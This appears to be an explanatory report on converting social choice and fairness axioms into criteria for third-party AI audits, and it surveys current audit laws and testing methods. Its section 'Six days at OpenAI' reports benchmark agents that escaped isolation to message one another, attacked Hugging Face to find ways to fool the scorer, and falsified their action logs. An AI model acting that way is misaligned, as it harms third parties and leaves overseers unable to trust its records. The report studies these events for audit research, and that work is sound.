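# Turning Normative Axioms into Auditable Requirements for Third-Party AI Audits

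## What is a normative axiom, and what makes a requirement auditable?

A normative axiom is a desirable property of a decision procedure, stated exactly enough that a procedure either has it or lacks it. For example, "swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result" is an axiom, while "treat all voters equally" is too vague to be one. Most axioms come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. They have been the field's main tool since Kenneth Arrow's research in the 1950s. Fairness theory has similarly exact properties for rules that sort people, such as a rule for granting loans.

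AI systems now do some of this work. They summarize what many people want, and they rank and screen applicants. Outside bodies have begun to audit such systems, and auditors need a benchmark. Whether axioms could serve as that benchmark depends on their exact content and on what an auditor must have before giving an opinion.

### One vote among three options

Three voters must choose among a, b and c. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, c, a; and voter 3 ranks them b, a, c. This list of rankings is a profile, written R. A social choice function F takes any profile and returns an outcome F(R), which is one winner or a set of tied winners. Plurality rule, which picks the option with the most first places, returns b here.

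The example comes from *What's in an axiom?*, a working paper by Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025). They treat a rule F as a complete table that assigns an outcome to every profile. Three options allow six rankings, so three voters can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. An axiom admits some of these tables and excludes the rest. They add that mathematics cannot settle which axioms deserve support; that takes ethical argument.

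Anonymity requires that the outcome stay the same when voters swap ballots. Formally, F(R) = F(R∘σ) for every profile R and every permutation σ of the voters, where R∘σ is the same set of ballots reassigned among the voters.

Pareto efficiency requires that a rule never choose an alternative when another available one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. When rankings contain no ties, this means that if every voter ranks x above y, then y ∉ F(R). All three voters above put b ahead of c, so a rule that returns c for that profile violates the axiom.

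Participation requires that stating one's preferences never gives one a worse outcome than staying silent. For a rule with a single winner, this means voter i must never rank F(R₋ᵢ) above F(R), where R₋ᵢ is the profile without voter i. Some quite ordinary rules break this requirement. One such rule repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, choosing the earlier letter of the alphabet if options tie, and passes its ballots to their next choice. If voter 3's ballot is changed to c, a, b, each option starts with one first place, so a drops out, voter 1's ballot passes to b, and b wins. If a fourth voter then joins with the ballot a, b, c, option a has two first places and b and c have one each, so b drops out. Voter 2's ballot passes to c, which ties with a at two, so a drops out and c wins. By voting, the fourth voter has changed the winner from their second choice to their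 last.

Justified representation applies when a rule picks k items for n people, each of whom names a set Aᵢ of items they approve. The definition in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) says that a chosen set W fails if there is a group N′ for which all of the following hold:

- |N′| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve one of the k places;
- ⋂ Aᵢ ≠ ∅ over the members of N′, so they all approve at least one common item;
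- Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every member, so nobody in the group approves anything in W.

A rule satisfies the axiom if its choice passes for every profile and every k. Suppose nine people choose three statements. Six approve p, q and r, and three approve only s. Choosing the three most popular statements leaves three people without any statement they approve. Those three all approve s, and their group is large enough (9/3 = 3) that the choice fails. Replacing r with s fixes the failure.

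### Fairness criteria are exact properties too

Fairness theory is mostly about rules that judge one person at a time. For example, a lender approves (D = 1) or refuses (D = 0) each applicant. G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and S is the lender's estimate of the probability of repayment.

- Demographic parity: every group has the same approval rate, so P(D = 1 | G = g) does not vary with g.
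- Equal error rates: among people who would repay, each group has the same share of refusals, and among people who would not, the same share of approvals. P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = g) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g) do not vary with g.
- Calibration: a score of 0.7 goes with 70% repayment in every group. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.
- Treating similar people alike: if d(x, x′) measures how far two applicants differ in ways that matter to the decision, their scores may differ by no more than that, so |S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

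These are different demands. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would make no errors, but it would have a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points.

Like a voting axiom, each criterion on the list either holds or does not for a given rule and population. The three group criteria depend on who applies as well as on the rule, so the same model can meet them in one city and fail them in another. The criterion for similar people depends less on who applies, but someone has to choose d, and much of the moral argument is implicit in that choice.

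### Single-profile and multi-profile axioms

An axiom's dimensionality is the number of cases an auditor may have to compare to prove that a rule violates it. Endriss and Schmidtlein define it as the smallest k such that, for any rule that breaks the axiom, some k profiles and their outcomes are enough to show the violation.

Pareto efficiency has dimensionality 1, which makes it a single-profile axiom. The ballots and the winner c are enough to prove a violation. Anonymity has dimensionality 2, because checking it requires comparing the winner b with the winner when different voters cast the same ballots. Participation also compares two profiles, one with a given voter and one without. Axioms like these are called multi-profile axioms.

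A few axioms that look simple take far more checking. Nondictatorship requires only that no single voter's favourite wins every time. To prove that voter 1 is a dictator, an auditor must check every profile, because a single exception would show that voter 1 is not one. There are 216 profiles in the small vote and 6¹⁰, about 60 million, with ten voters.

The same two categories apply to the fairness criteria, except for the group criteria. For example, no single decision or pair of decisions can violate demographic parity.

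| Property | Least evidence that can show a violation |
|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | One profile and its outcome |
| Justified representation | One set of approvals and the chosen items |
| Anonymity | Two outcomes, for the same ballots in different hands |
| Participation | Two outcomes, with and without one person |
| Treating similar people alike | Two applicants' details and their scores |
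| Demographic parity | A sample of decisions from each group |
| Equal error rates, calibration | The same, plus what later proved true of each person |

A file of past decisions can be enough to catch a breach of a single-profile axiom, provided the file records what people wanted. To test participation, the auditor must be able to rerun the system on changed inputs, because the file will almost never contain the same vote held both with and without one person. Error rates are hard to check for a different reason, which is that a lender does not normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

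Dimensionality measures what it takes to prove a violation, and proving compliance is harder. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) distinguish requiring an outcome to be Pareto-optimal from requiring a rule to be Pareto-efficient. A rule can pick Pareto-optimal outcomes for some profiles but not others, so finding no violations in the tested cases supports a claim about those outcomes, but not yet about the rule. The choice of profiles also matters. In the altered vote above (a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b), no option ranks above another on every ballot, so Pareto efficiency permits any result, and an auditor who tested only profiles like this one would pass every rule.

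### The parts of an audit

Accountants have defined the parts of an audit in the most detail. Their international standard for matters other than past financial accounts, ISAE 3000, appears in national editions such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). The standard calls for a subject matter (say, a hiring tool's decisions), criteria to judge it against, evidence that is sufficient in quantity and quality, and a written conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence.

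An auditor's conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the tool met the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest a material problem. If the criterion is an axiom such as justified representation, a reasonable-assurance conclusion would be "the system satisfies justified representation", while a limited-assurance conclusion would be "nothing in our work suggested that it does not".

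The Australian edition, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, which are relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. It excludes vague descriptions of expectations, and by reliability it means that different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Axioms look strong on reliability. Two auditors could disagree over whether a system is "fair to minorities", but given the same approvals and the same chosen items, they must reach the same conclusion about justified representation. The edition also accepts criteria from scholarly journals and books, so axioms can qualify despite their academic origin. They look weaker on completeness, because a system can satisfy an axiom and still fail people in ways they care about more. The edition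 also warns that even reasonable assurance is less than absolute, partly because auditors test selectively. This is a serious limitation when a criterion must hold "for every profile", since selective tests leave some profiles unchecked.

An opinion can also fall between a pass and a fail. The AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017), an earlier text from Australia's standard-setter, provides for a qualified conclusion, which holds "except for" a named matter. It also provides for an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to conclude.

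A third-party audit is done by a body independent of both the developer and its customers. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast it with internal audits, whose results seldom reach anyone outside the company. The external auditors they describe include audit firms, researchers, civil society groups and the "notified bodies" that EU member states designate to check high-risk AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that being a separate organization is not enough, and that auditors should also disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a study of one system, typically lasting a few weeks and done mostly through its programming interface. The highest is continuous verification able to detect deliberate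 deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### What the auditor can see

These levels differ largely in access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the usual vocabulary. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activations and allows the auditor to retrain the model experimentally. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Usage varies a little; *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), for example, counts source code as part of white-box access.

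Outside-the-box access alone does not let an auditor run any tests, as Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques shows. An auditor with logs and no query access could look for breaches of Pareto efficiency in recorded cases, but could do very little to check participation.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and software is easy to query repeatedly. Casper and colleagues argue that this access falls well short of what audits need. There are too many possible inputs to cover, auditors must guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just those cases.

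The case for black-box auditing is stronger for axioms than for most safety questions. An axiom in Endriss and Schmidtlein's sense is a property of the table that maps profiles to outcomes, and each query reveals one entry. If the table satisfies anonymity, so does the rule, whatever the model's weights are. The objections about coverage and tampering still apply, because both limit how much of the table an auditor can read and trust.

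### What an axiom leaves open

Suppose a city council receives 1,000 public comments, each from a different person, and uses an AI system to pick five to read aloud at a meeting. A regulation says the selection must satisfy justified representation. Under this axiom, a group of 1,000/5 = 200 people with something in common must not go unrepresented. An auditor would still have many questions to ask beyond this threshold.

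An auditable requirement must specify whose preferences count. The council may care about all residents, most of whom wrote nothing, and not just the 1,000 commenters. The requirement must also specify the inputs on which the axiom has to hold. These could be last year's consultations, next year's, or every set of comments anyone could submit, though no auditor can test every possible set.

Participants in a public consultation also don't mark whether they approve of each of the other 999 comments. Someone has to ask them or infer their approval from what they wrote, and different methods can give different verdicts on the same five comments.

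Tolerance is harder to settle, because the axiom allows no violations. A rule that makes one bad selection in ten thousand does not satisfy it. Whether to accept a violation rate below 1%, or to treat a silenced group of 200 differently from one of 600, is for the regulator to decide, since the axiom gives no basis for either choice.

Last, the requirement has to specify what observation would show failure. Here it would be a comment and a list of at least 200 people who approve of it but don't approve of any of the five selected comments. An auditor can produce that list only after the council has decided what counts as approval.

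## What do third-party AI audits check today?

An auditor of an AI system can check a documented process, a company's claim or a measured outcome. To check a process, the auditor looks for evidence that the company took certain steps, such as writing a risk assessment. To check a claim, the auditor finds out whether something the company has stated is true, for example that its monitoring software catches AI agents that break the rules. To check an outcome, the auditor looks at what the system did, such as how many women a hiring tool shortlisted.

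Most current audit criteria cover processes rather than the outcomes that normative axioms concern. Audits of the largest AI developers, which are only now beginning, also check claims about safety controls. Few audits measure outcomes, and the clearest example comes from a city law on hiring.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions in the city, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

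The city's rules specify the calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the tool puts forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio of group g = (selection rate of g) / (highest selection rate of any group)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats this calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women.

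If every group's ratio is 1, the tool satisfies demographic parity exactly. A ratio below 1 can correspond to a large or small demographic parity gap. The gap here is 10 percentage points, but a tool that selected 4% of men and 3% of women would have the same ratio of 0.75 and a gap of only 1 percentage point.

Some tools only give each candidate a score. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and compares those shares in the same way. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while hardly any women get an interview.

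Neither the law nor the city's rules set a minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.30 could publish that number and keep using the tool under Local Law 144. Other discrimination law still applies, including the source of the best-known threshold, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. New York calculates the ratio the same way. The women's ratio of 0.75 would fall below the federal threshold, but the city could not object to it under Local Law 144.

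The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb. Agencies may act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and may disregard larger ones that rest on small numbers. The numbers in the example are so small that if the tool had put forward two more women, their ratio would have been 0.81, above the four-fifths threshold. Even if the tool gave every candidate the same chance, a gap at least as wide as the one observed would occur in about one sample in six.

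An auditor can usually do all this from records of past selections, without examining the model. The rules also let an employer rely on records pooled from several employers, provided it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Vendors can therefore commission one audit for many customers. But whether a tool meets demographic parity depends on who applies, so an acceptable pooled ratio may not reflect the ratio at any particular employer.

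The law sets no pass mark, so a tool cannot fail its bias audit. Although the law contains a formula for outcomes, compliance depends on whether the employer has an independent auditor complete the audit on time, using the right calculation, and publishes the summary.

### Turning a law into audit criteria

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam and colleagues drew partly on their experience of conducting these New York audits. They found that laws calling for AI audits gave auditors little guidance on how to perform them, and that quality could therefore vary widely between auditors. To address this, they propose a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard.

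The criteria are a list of verifiable or observable conditions, all of which the system must satisfy. The auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each condition from evidence the audit can provide. The audit must also produce a definite result, such as a pass or a fail. Lam and colleagues contrast this with a risk assessment, which may produce an open-ended list of concerns.

They add some conditions on the audit itself:

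- the criteria are standardized and open to the public;
- the audit measures compliance with a specific law or standard;
- auditors have standard training and accreditation;
- at least part of the result is public.

The audit starts with questionnaires or interviews to establish what the system is and which parts of the company are relevant. The company then submits documents for each criterion. The auditor makes a preliminary judgment, asks for more where needed, and verifies the evidence. The auditor either runs the tests itself ("direct assessment") or examines how well the company ran them ("indirect verification"). Lam and colleagues think direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification can save effort at companies with their own audit teams.

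The criteria for Local Law 144 cover how a tool is assessed for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups. An auditor can answer yes or no to "Someone qualified calculated the impact ratio for every required group", so it could be a criterion. "The tool treats women fairly" could not be one, because the law sets no threshold for deciding whether it is true.

An auditor can give an unambiguous opinion on whether a system satisfies an axiom such as justified representation, but the necessary evidence is harder to get because companies seldom record what each person approved of. A criterion auditor also takes the requirements from a law or standard, and so cannot fail a system for violating justified representation unless someone with authority has required it.

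### European audits

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the broadest audit duty now in operation. This duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Duties for the first group the European Commission designated began in August 2023. Each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's duties of care and any commitments the company has made under certain EU codes of conduct, then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The Commission's rules for these audits require reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the two levels that accountants use.

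Much of the audit concerns process. Every year a platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to fundamental rights and public debate, and must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Act has no formula for damage to public debate, so an auditor can assess whether the platform looked for such damage competently and acted on what it found, but cannot compare a measurement with a limit.

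One duty comes closer to an exact property. A very large platform must offer at least one version of its recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. An auditor could create two accounts that use this version with the same settings and follow the same people, give them different viewing histories, and compare their feeds. If the histories change the feed, the version appears to rely on profiling. This resembles a test of anonymity, in which the auditor changes something that should not affect the result and checks whether it does.

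The EU's AI Act uses a different mechanism, called conformity assessment. Before selling a "high-risk" system, its provider must show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, an outside examiner called a notified body must review the provider's quality management and technical documentation, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards and chooses to assess itself. AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, is assessed as part of that approval.

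The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

In New York, an outside auditor must calculate a fairness ratio for hiring tools, but the audit law attaches no consequences to the result. The EU holds providers of these tools to binding requirements, including examining training data for bias, but doesn't require an outside check or specify a ratio.

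### Audits of frontier developers

Proposals for auditing the companies that build the most capable models go well beyond current practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own safety policies, the law, and industry best practice.

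They regard the lowest of their four assurance levels as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization. At the lower levels, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. An axiom is such a property, so auditors could check one without waiting for the levels that are not yet feasible.

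Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define metrics and criteria, and want those criteria protected against gaming. This is in tension with criterion audits, for which Lam and colleagues want standardized, public criteria. The conflict is milder for axioms than for most safety tests. Knowing the definition of justified representation does little to help a company game the audit, and an auditor can publish the axiom while keeping the test cases secret.

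Some US states have begun to legislate on AI audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, and regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. Developers must also publish, follow and annually update a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Since each developer writes its own framework, two companies could pass their audits while meeting quite different standards.

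California and Virginia have focused on who may audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's two new measures set up working groups on standards for auditors and a state register, and bar anyone not on the register from conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures may improve the supply of competent auditors, but they do not specify what an auditor should test.

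On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary, one-page federal accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that it is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The accord states that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

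The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists the ones the companies have now accepted:

| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for building technical controls | December 2026 |
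| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a board committee on compliance | January 2027 |

The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors would presumably use, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Stan points out that no date is set for finishing an audit.

It is also unclear what the auditors are supposed to judge. In September their job was to assess whether a company's controls worked, which is a check on a claim. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Read literally, that means examining what the models do, which is a much larger task. A company's controls could all work as designed while its models misbehaved in a way that no control covered.

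### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation from the summer of 2026 shows more concretely what auditors of a frontier developer may get to see. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to break into software through a specified flaw. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for clues about how to fool the benchmark's scoring program.

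METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the primary account of the outside work. METR, which evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
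2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. An answer to any of these questions might have told outsiders more about the risk of the behaviour recurring.

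Within those limits, OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 such records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI provided a broader one. The team then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Based on this sample, it estimated that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is good audit practice because it gave METR its own reason to think the evidence was nearly complete.

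The reliability of the records was harder to establish. In about 7% of them, agents had faked entries so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found only small, obvious trial fakes, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model's work was often unreliable and that it too readily accepted the agents' own account of events.

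The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done, but could not test whether different instructions would have changed its behavior.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published report. For example, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

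Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the sole external investigation of the breach, though OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. They add that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. That law defines a reportable incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents were taking part in an evaluation.

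METR examined an AI system's actual behaviour more closely than most of the audits above require. But its work was not a criterion audit, because the seven questions were about what had happened and none had a standard that OpenAI or its models could pass or fail.

### Is there a social choice axiom in any of this?

| Regime | What the outsider judges | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity | Measured outcome, no pass mark |
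| Digital Services Act | Risk assessment, countermeasures, transparency, user choice | Mostly documented process |
| AI Act, biometrics | Quality management and technical documentation | Mostly documented process |
| AI Act, hiring and credit | Nothing, as the provider assesses itself | None for an outsider |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with safety duties, including the developer's own framework | Mostly documented process |
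| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | Company claim |
| METR's investigation | Seven questions about one incident | Measured behaviour, no benchmark |

None of these regimes contains a social choice axiom, and none requires an auditor to find out what several people prefer and compare that with what a system chose for them. Local Law 144 comes closest to fairness theory, but it requires employers only to report departures from demographic parity, not to eliminate them. The EU's rule on feeds without profiling is somewhat like an axiom in form, but it restricts the data a feed may use, and a feed serves one user at a time. The rules for frontier developers address catastrophic risks and loss of control.

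This leaves out systems that combine many people's views, such as one that picks public comments for a city council. An axiom for these systems could still enter an audit without a new law. Platforms' yearly audits already cover their commitments under certain EU codes of conduct, so if such a code included justified representation, an auditor would check it. A developer could also publish a claim that its system satisfies the axiom and invite an auditor to verify it, the kind of work Brundage and colleagues propose. But an auditor with METR's access, who could read records but not run the main model, could not test a multi-profile axiom such as participation.

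## How can an axiom be rewritten as a test of an AI system?

The axioms of social choice theory describe voting rules, but most AI systems don't involve voting. Before an auditor can test such a system against an axiom, someone has to decide what counts as a ballot, what counts as the outcome, and how to tell which of two outcomes a person would prefer.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating a deployed system as a function:

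f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the input, such as a user's question, and Y is the system's output. Each Pᵢ is one stakeholder's stated preferences over the outputs. For a given X, the system takes several stakeholders' preferences and returns one output, so it is a social choice function.

Their example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. It has ten stakeholders. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight universities each want their own agenda to feature prominently. When a student asks, "What can I study if I like playing and thinking about video games?", the chatbot replies with the country's top three computer science degrees.

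The student supplies X here and does not count as a stakeholder, though a regulator might well object to that exclusion. Bachmann and colleagues also exclude the company that runs the system from the stakeholders, because it decides what f is.

A stated preference can be an ordinary sentence, as long as someone can use it to compare two outputs. Y₁ ⪰ᵢ Y₂ means that stakeholder i finds Y₁ at least as good as Y₂, and Y₁ ≻ᵢ Y₂ means that i finds Y₁ better than Y₂.

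Many deployed systems ignore such preferences or provide no way to enter them. The Habermas machine, which helps a group deliberate, does fit the model. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), it turns the members' opinions into possible group statements and relies on voting to choose among them. Here X is the topic, each Pᵢ is one member's opinion, and Y is the winning statement.

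The effort needed for testing depends on how the preferences get into the system. If the company adds them to the instructions that accompany each question, an auditor with suitable access can delete one preference and ask the question again. If the company used them to train the model, removing one requires training another model.

### Participation, step by step

In the notation above, participation requires that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ⪰ᵢ f(X, P₋ᵢ) for every stakeholder i, where P₋ᵢ is everyone's preferences except i's. The test follows from the definition:

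1. Choose a question and run the system with all the preferences.
2. Delete stakeholder i's preferences and run it again on the same question.
3. Find out which output i prefers. If it is the one produced without i, record a violation.
4. Repeat for the other stakeholders and for more questions.
5. Divide the number of violations by the number of comparisons. This is the violation rate.

For example, an auditor with 200 student questions would run each one once with all ten stakeholders and ten more times, leaving out a different stakeholder each time. This gives 2,200 answers and 2,000 comparisons. If the missing stakeholder is better off in 90 of the comparisons, the violation rate is 4.5%.

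A system could break this axiom deliberately. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a system may use stated preferences to advance its own core objective. Suppose the chatbot's owner sells advertising. A university that says how badly it wants video-game fans also reveals what a paid placement would be worth to it, so the chatbot could leave the university out of its free answers.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so some apparent violations may be due to chance. Even if it ignores the parents' associations completely, its answers with and without their preferences will differ, and if the associations always prefer one of the two, about half the comparisons will look like violations. The auditor can measure this effect by running the full set of inputs twice and checking how often each stakeholder prefers the second answer. If these identical runs also give 45%, a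 participation figure of 45% could be due to chance alone.

The rate also depends heavily on which questions and preferences the auditor picks, so Bachmann and colleagues call for shared benchmarks. An auditor can't avoid the problem by showing that a system closely imitates a good voting rule. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) trained neural networks on the results of three standard rules and found that accurate imitation didn't guarantee that the networks respected the rules' axioms.

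A regulator who cares about one axiom needs the violation rate for that axiom, because an average over several can hide large differences between them. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) reports violation rates for rules that choose several winners, using real-world preferences over five options. For the single non-transferable vote, in which each voter names one option and the most-named options win, the violation rate averaged 5.5% over all the axioms. The rate was zero for justified representation, 12.5% for Pareto efficiency, and 33.9% for an axiom about options that beat every rival head-to-head.

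Figures for separate groups matter too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and scored how well the summaries represented the people who gave them. Every model did worse for people who described their own opinion as a minority one.

Some failures appear only across many answers. A chatbot that recommends three degrees must leave out most universities in each answer, and no single omission is unfair. A university that offers suitable courses and never appears has a much stronger complaint, but an auditor who scores each answer separately will miss the pattern.

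### Two tests for Pareto efficiency

Pareto efficiency compares an output only with alternatives that the system could have given. All ten stakeholders might be happiest with an answer that promises every student a free place, but the chatbot can't truthfully give it.

Ideally the auditor would compare the actual output with every possible alternative. A chatbot has far too many, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

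One way to test for Pareto efficiency is to sample alternatives. The auditor keeps the actual output, draws alternatives from the range of outputs the system could produce, and counts how often an alternative is better in the Pareto sense. But the auditor must understand that range very well, or the sample may miss better outputs even when they are fairly common. Stakeholders can help by proposing alternatives.

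The other shortcut is to compare the actual output with f(X), the output the system gives when it receives no stakeholder preferences. If f(X) is better for someone and worse for nobody, collecting everyone's views has made things worse. This test takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the range of possible outputs. But it compares the actual output with only one alternative, so it can't detect when both are poor.

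Neither shortcut helps much when stakeholders' interests conflict, because Pareto efficiency then permits almost any outcome. The eight universities compete for the same few lines of text, so the chatbot passes whatever order it lists them in. It would fail only if it missed an improvement that leaves no university worse off, such as adding scholarship deadlines. An auditor who reported "no violations of Pareto efficiency" would therefore have said very little about how the chatbot treats universities.

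### Systems that ignore everyone

A chatbot that ignores all ten stakeholders' preferences satisfies anonymity, because swapping those preferences between stakeholders can't change its answer. This is empty compliance, where a system meets the axiom without serving its purpose.

Bachmann and colleagues raise this problem for anonymity, and describe participation as a first step towards guaranteeing every stakeholder a real influence. Participation alone does not guarantee any influence, however. If the answer is the same with and without someone's preferences, stating them has not made the answer worse for that person, so the chatbot that ignores everyone satisfies participation as well.

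| Test | Result for a system that ignores all stakeholders |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Passes |
| Participation | Passes, apart from chance differences |
| Pareto efficiency, against the output without preferences | Passes, apart from chance differences |
| Pareto efficiency, against sampled alternatives | May fail |
| Responsiveness | Fails |

The last row shows the test an auditor needs to add. To check responsiveness, the auditor changes what one stakeholder wants, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the output shifts in the new direction more often than it would by chance. For example, the auditor could change the parents' associations' request from scholarships to evening courses. If evening courses appear in the answers no more often than before, the chatbot is not responding to the associations' request.

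Someone still has to decide how much influence is enough and whether all stakeholders should have the same amount. Strict anonymity would give eight universities eight times the weight of the parents' associations. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always a sensible requirement, because an AI system may affect some stakeholders much more than others.

### Degrees of violation

A violation rate measures how often a system breaks an axiom, but not how badly. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each result from 0 to 1 for two axioms that apply to rules that produce a full ranking.

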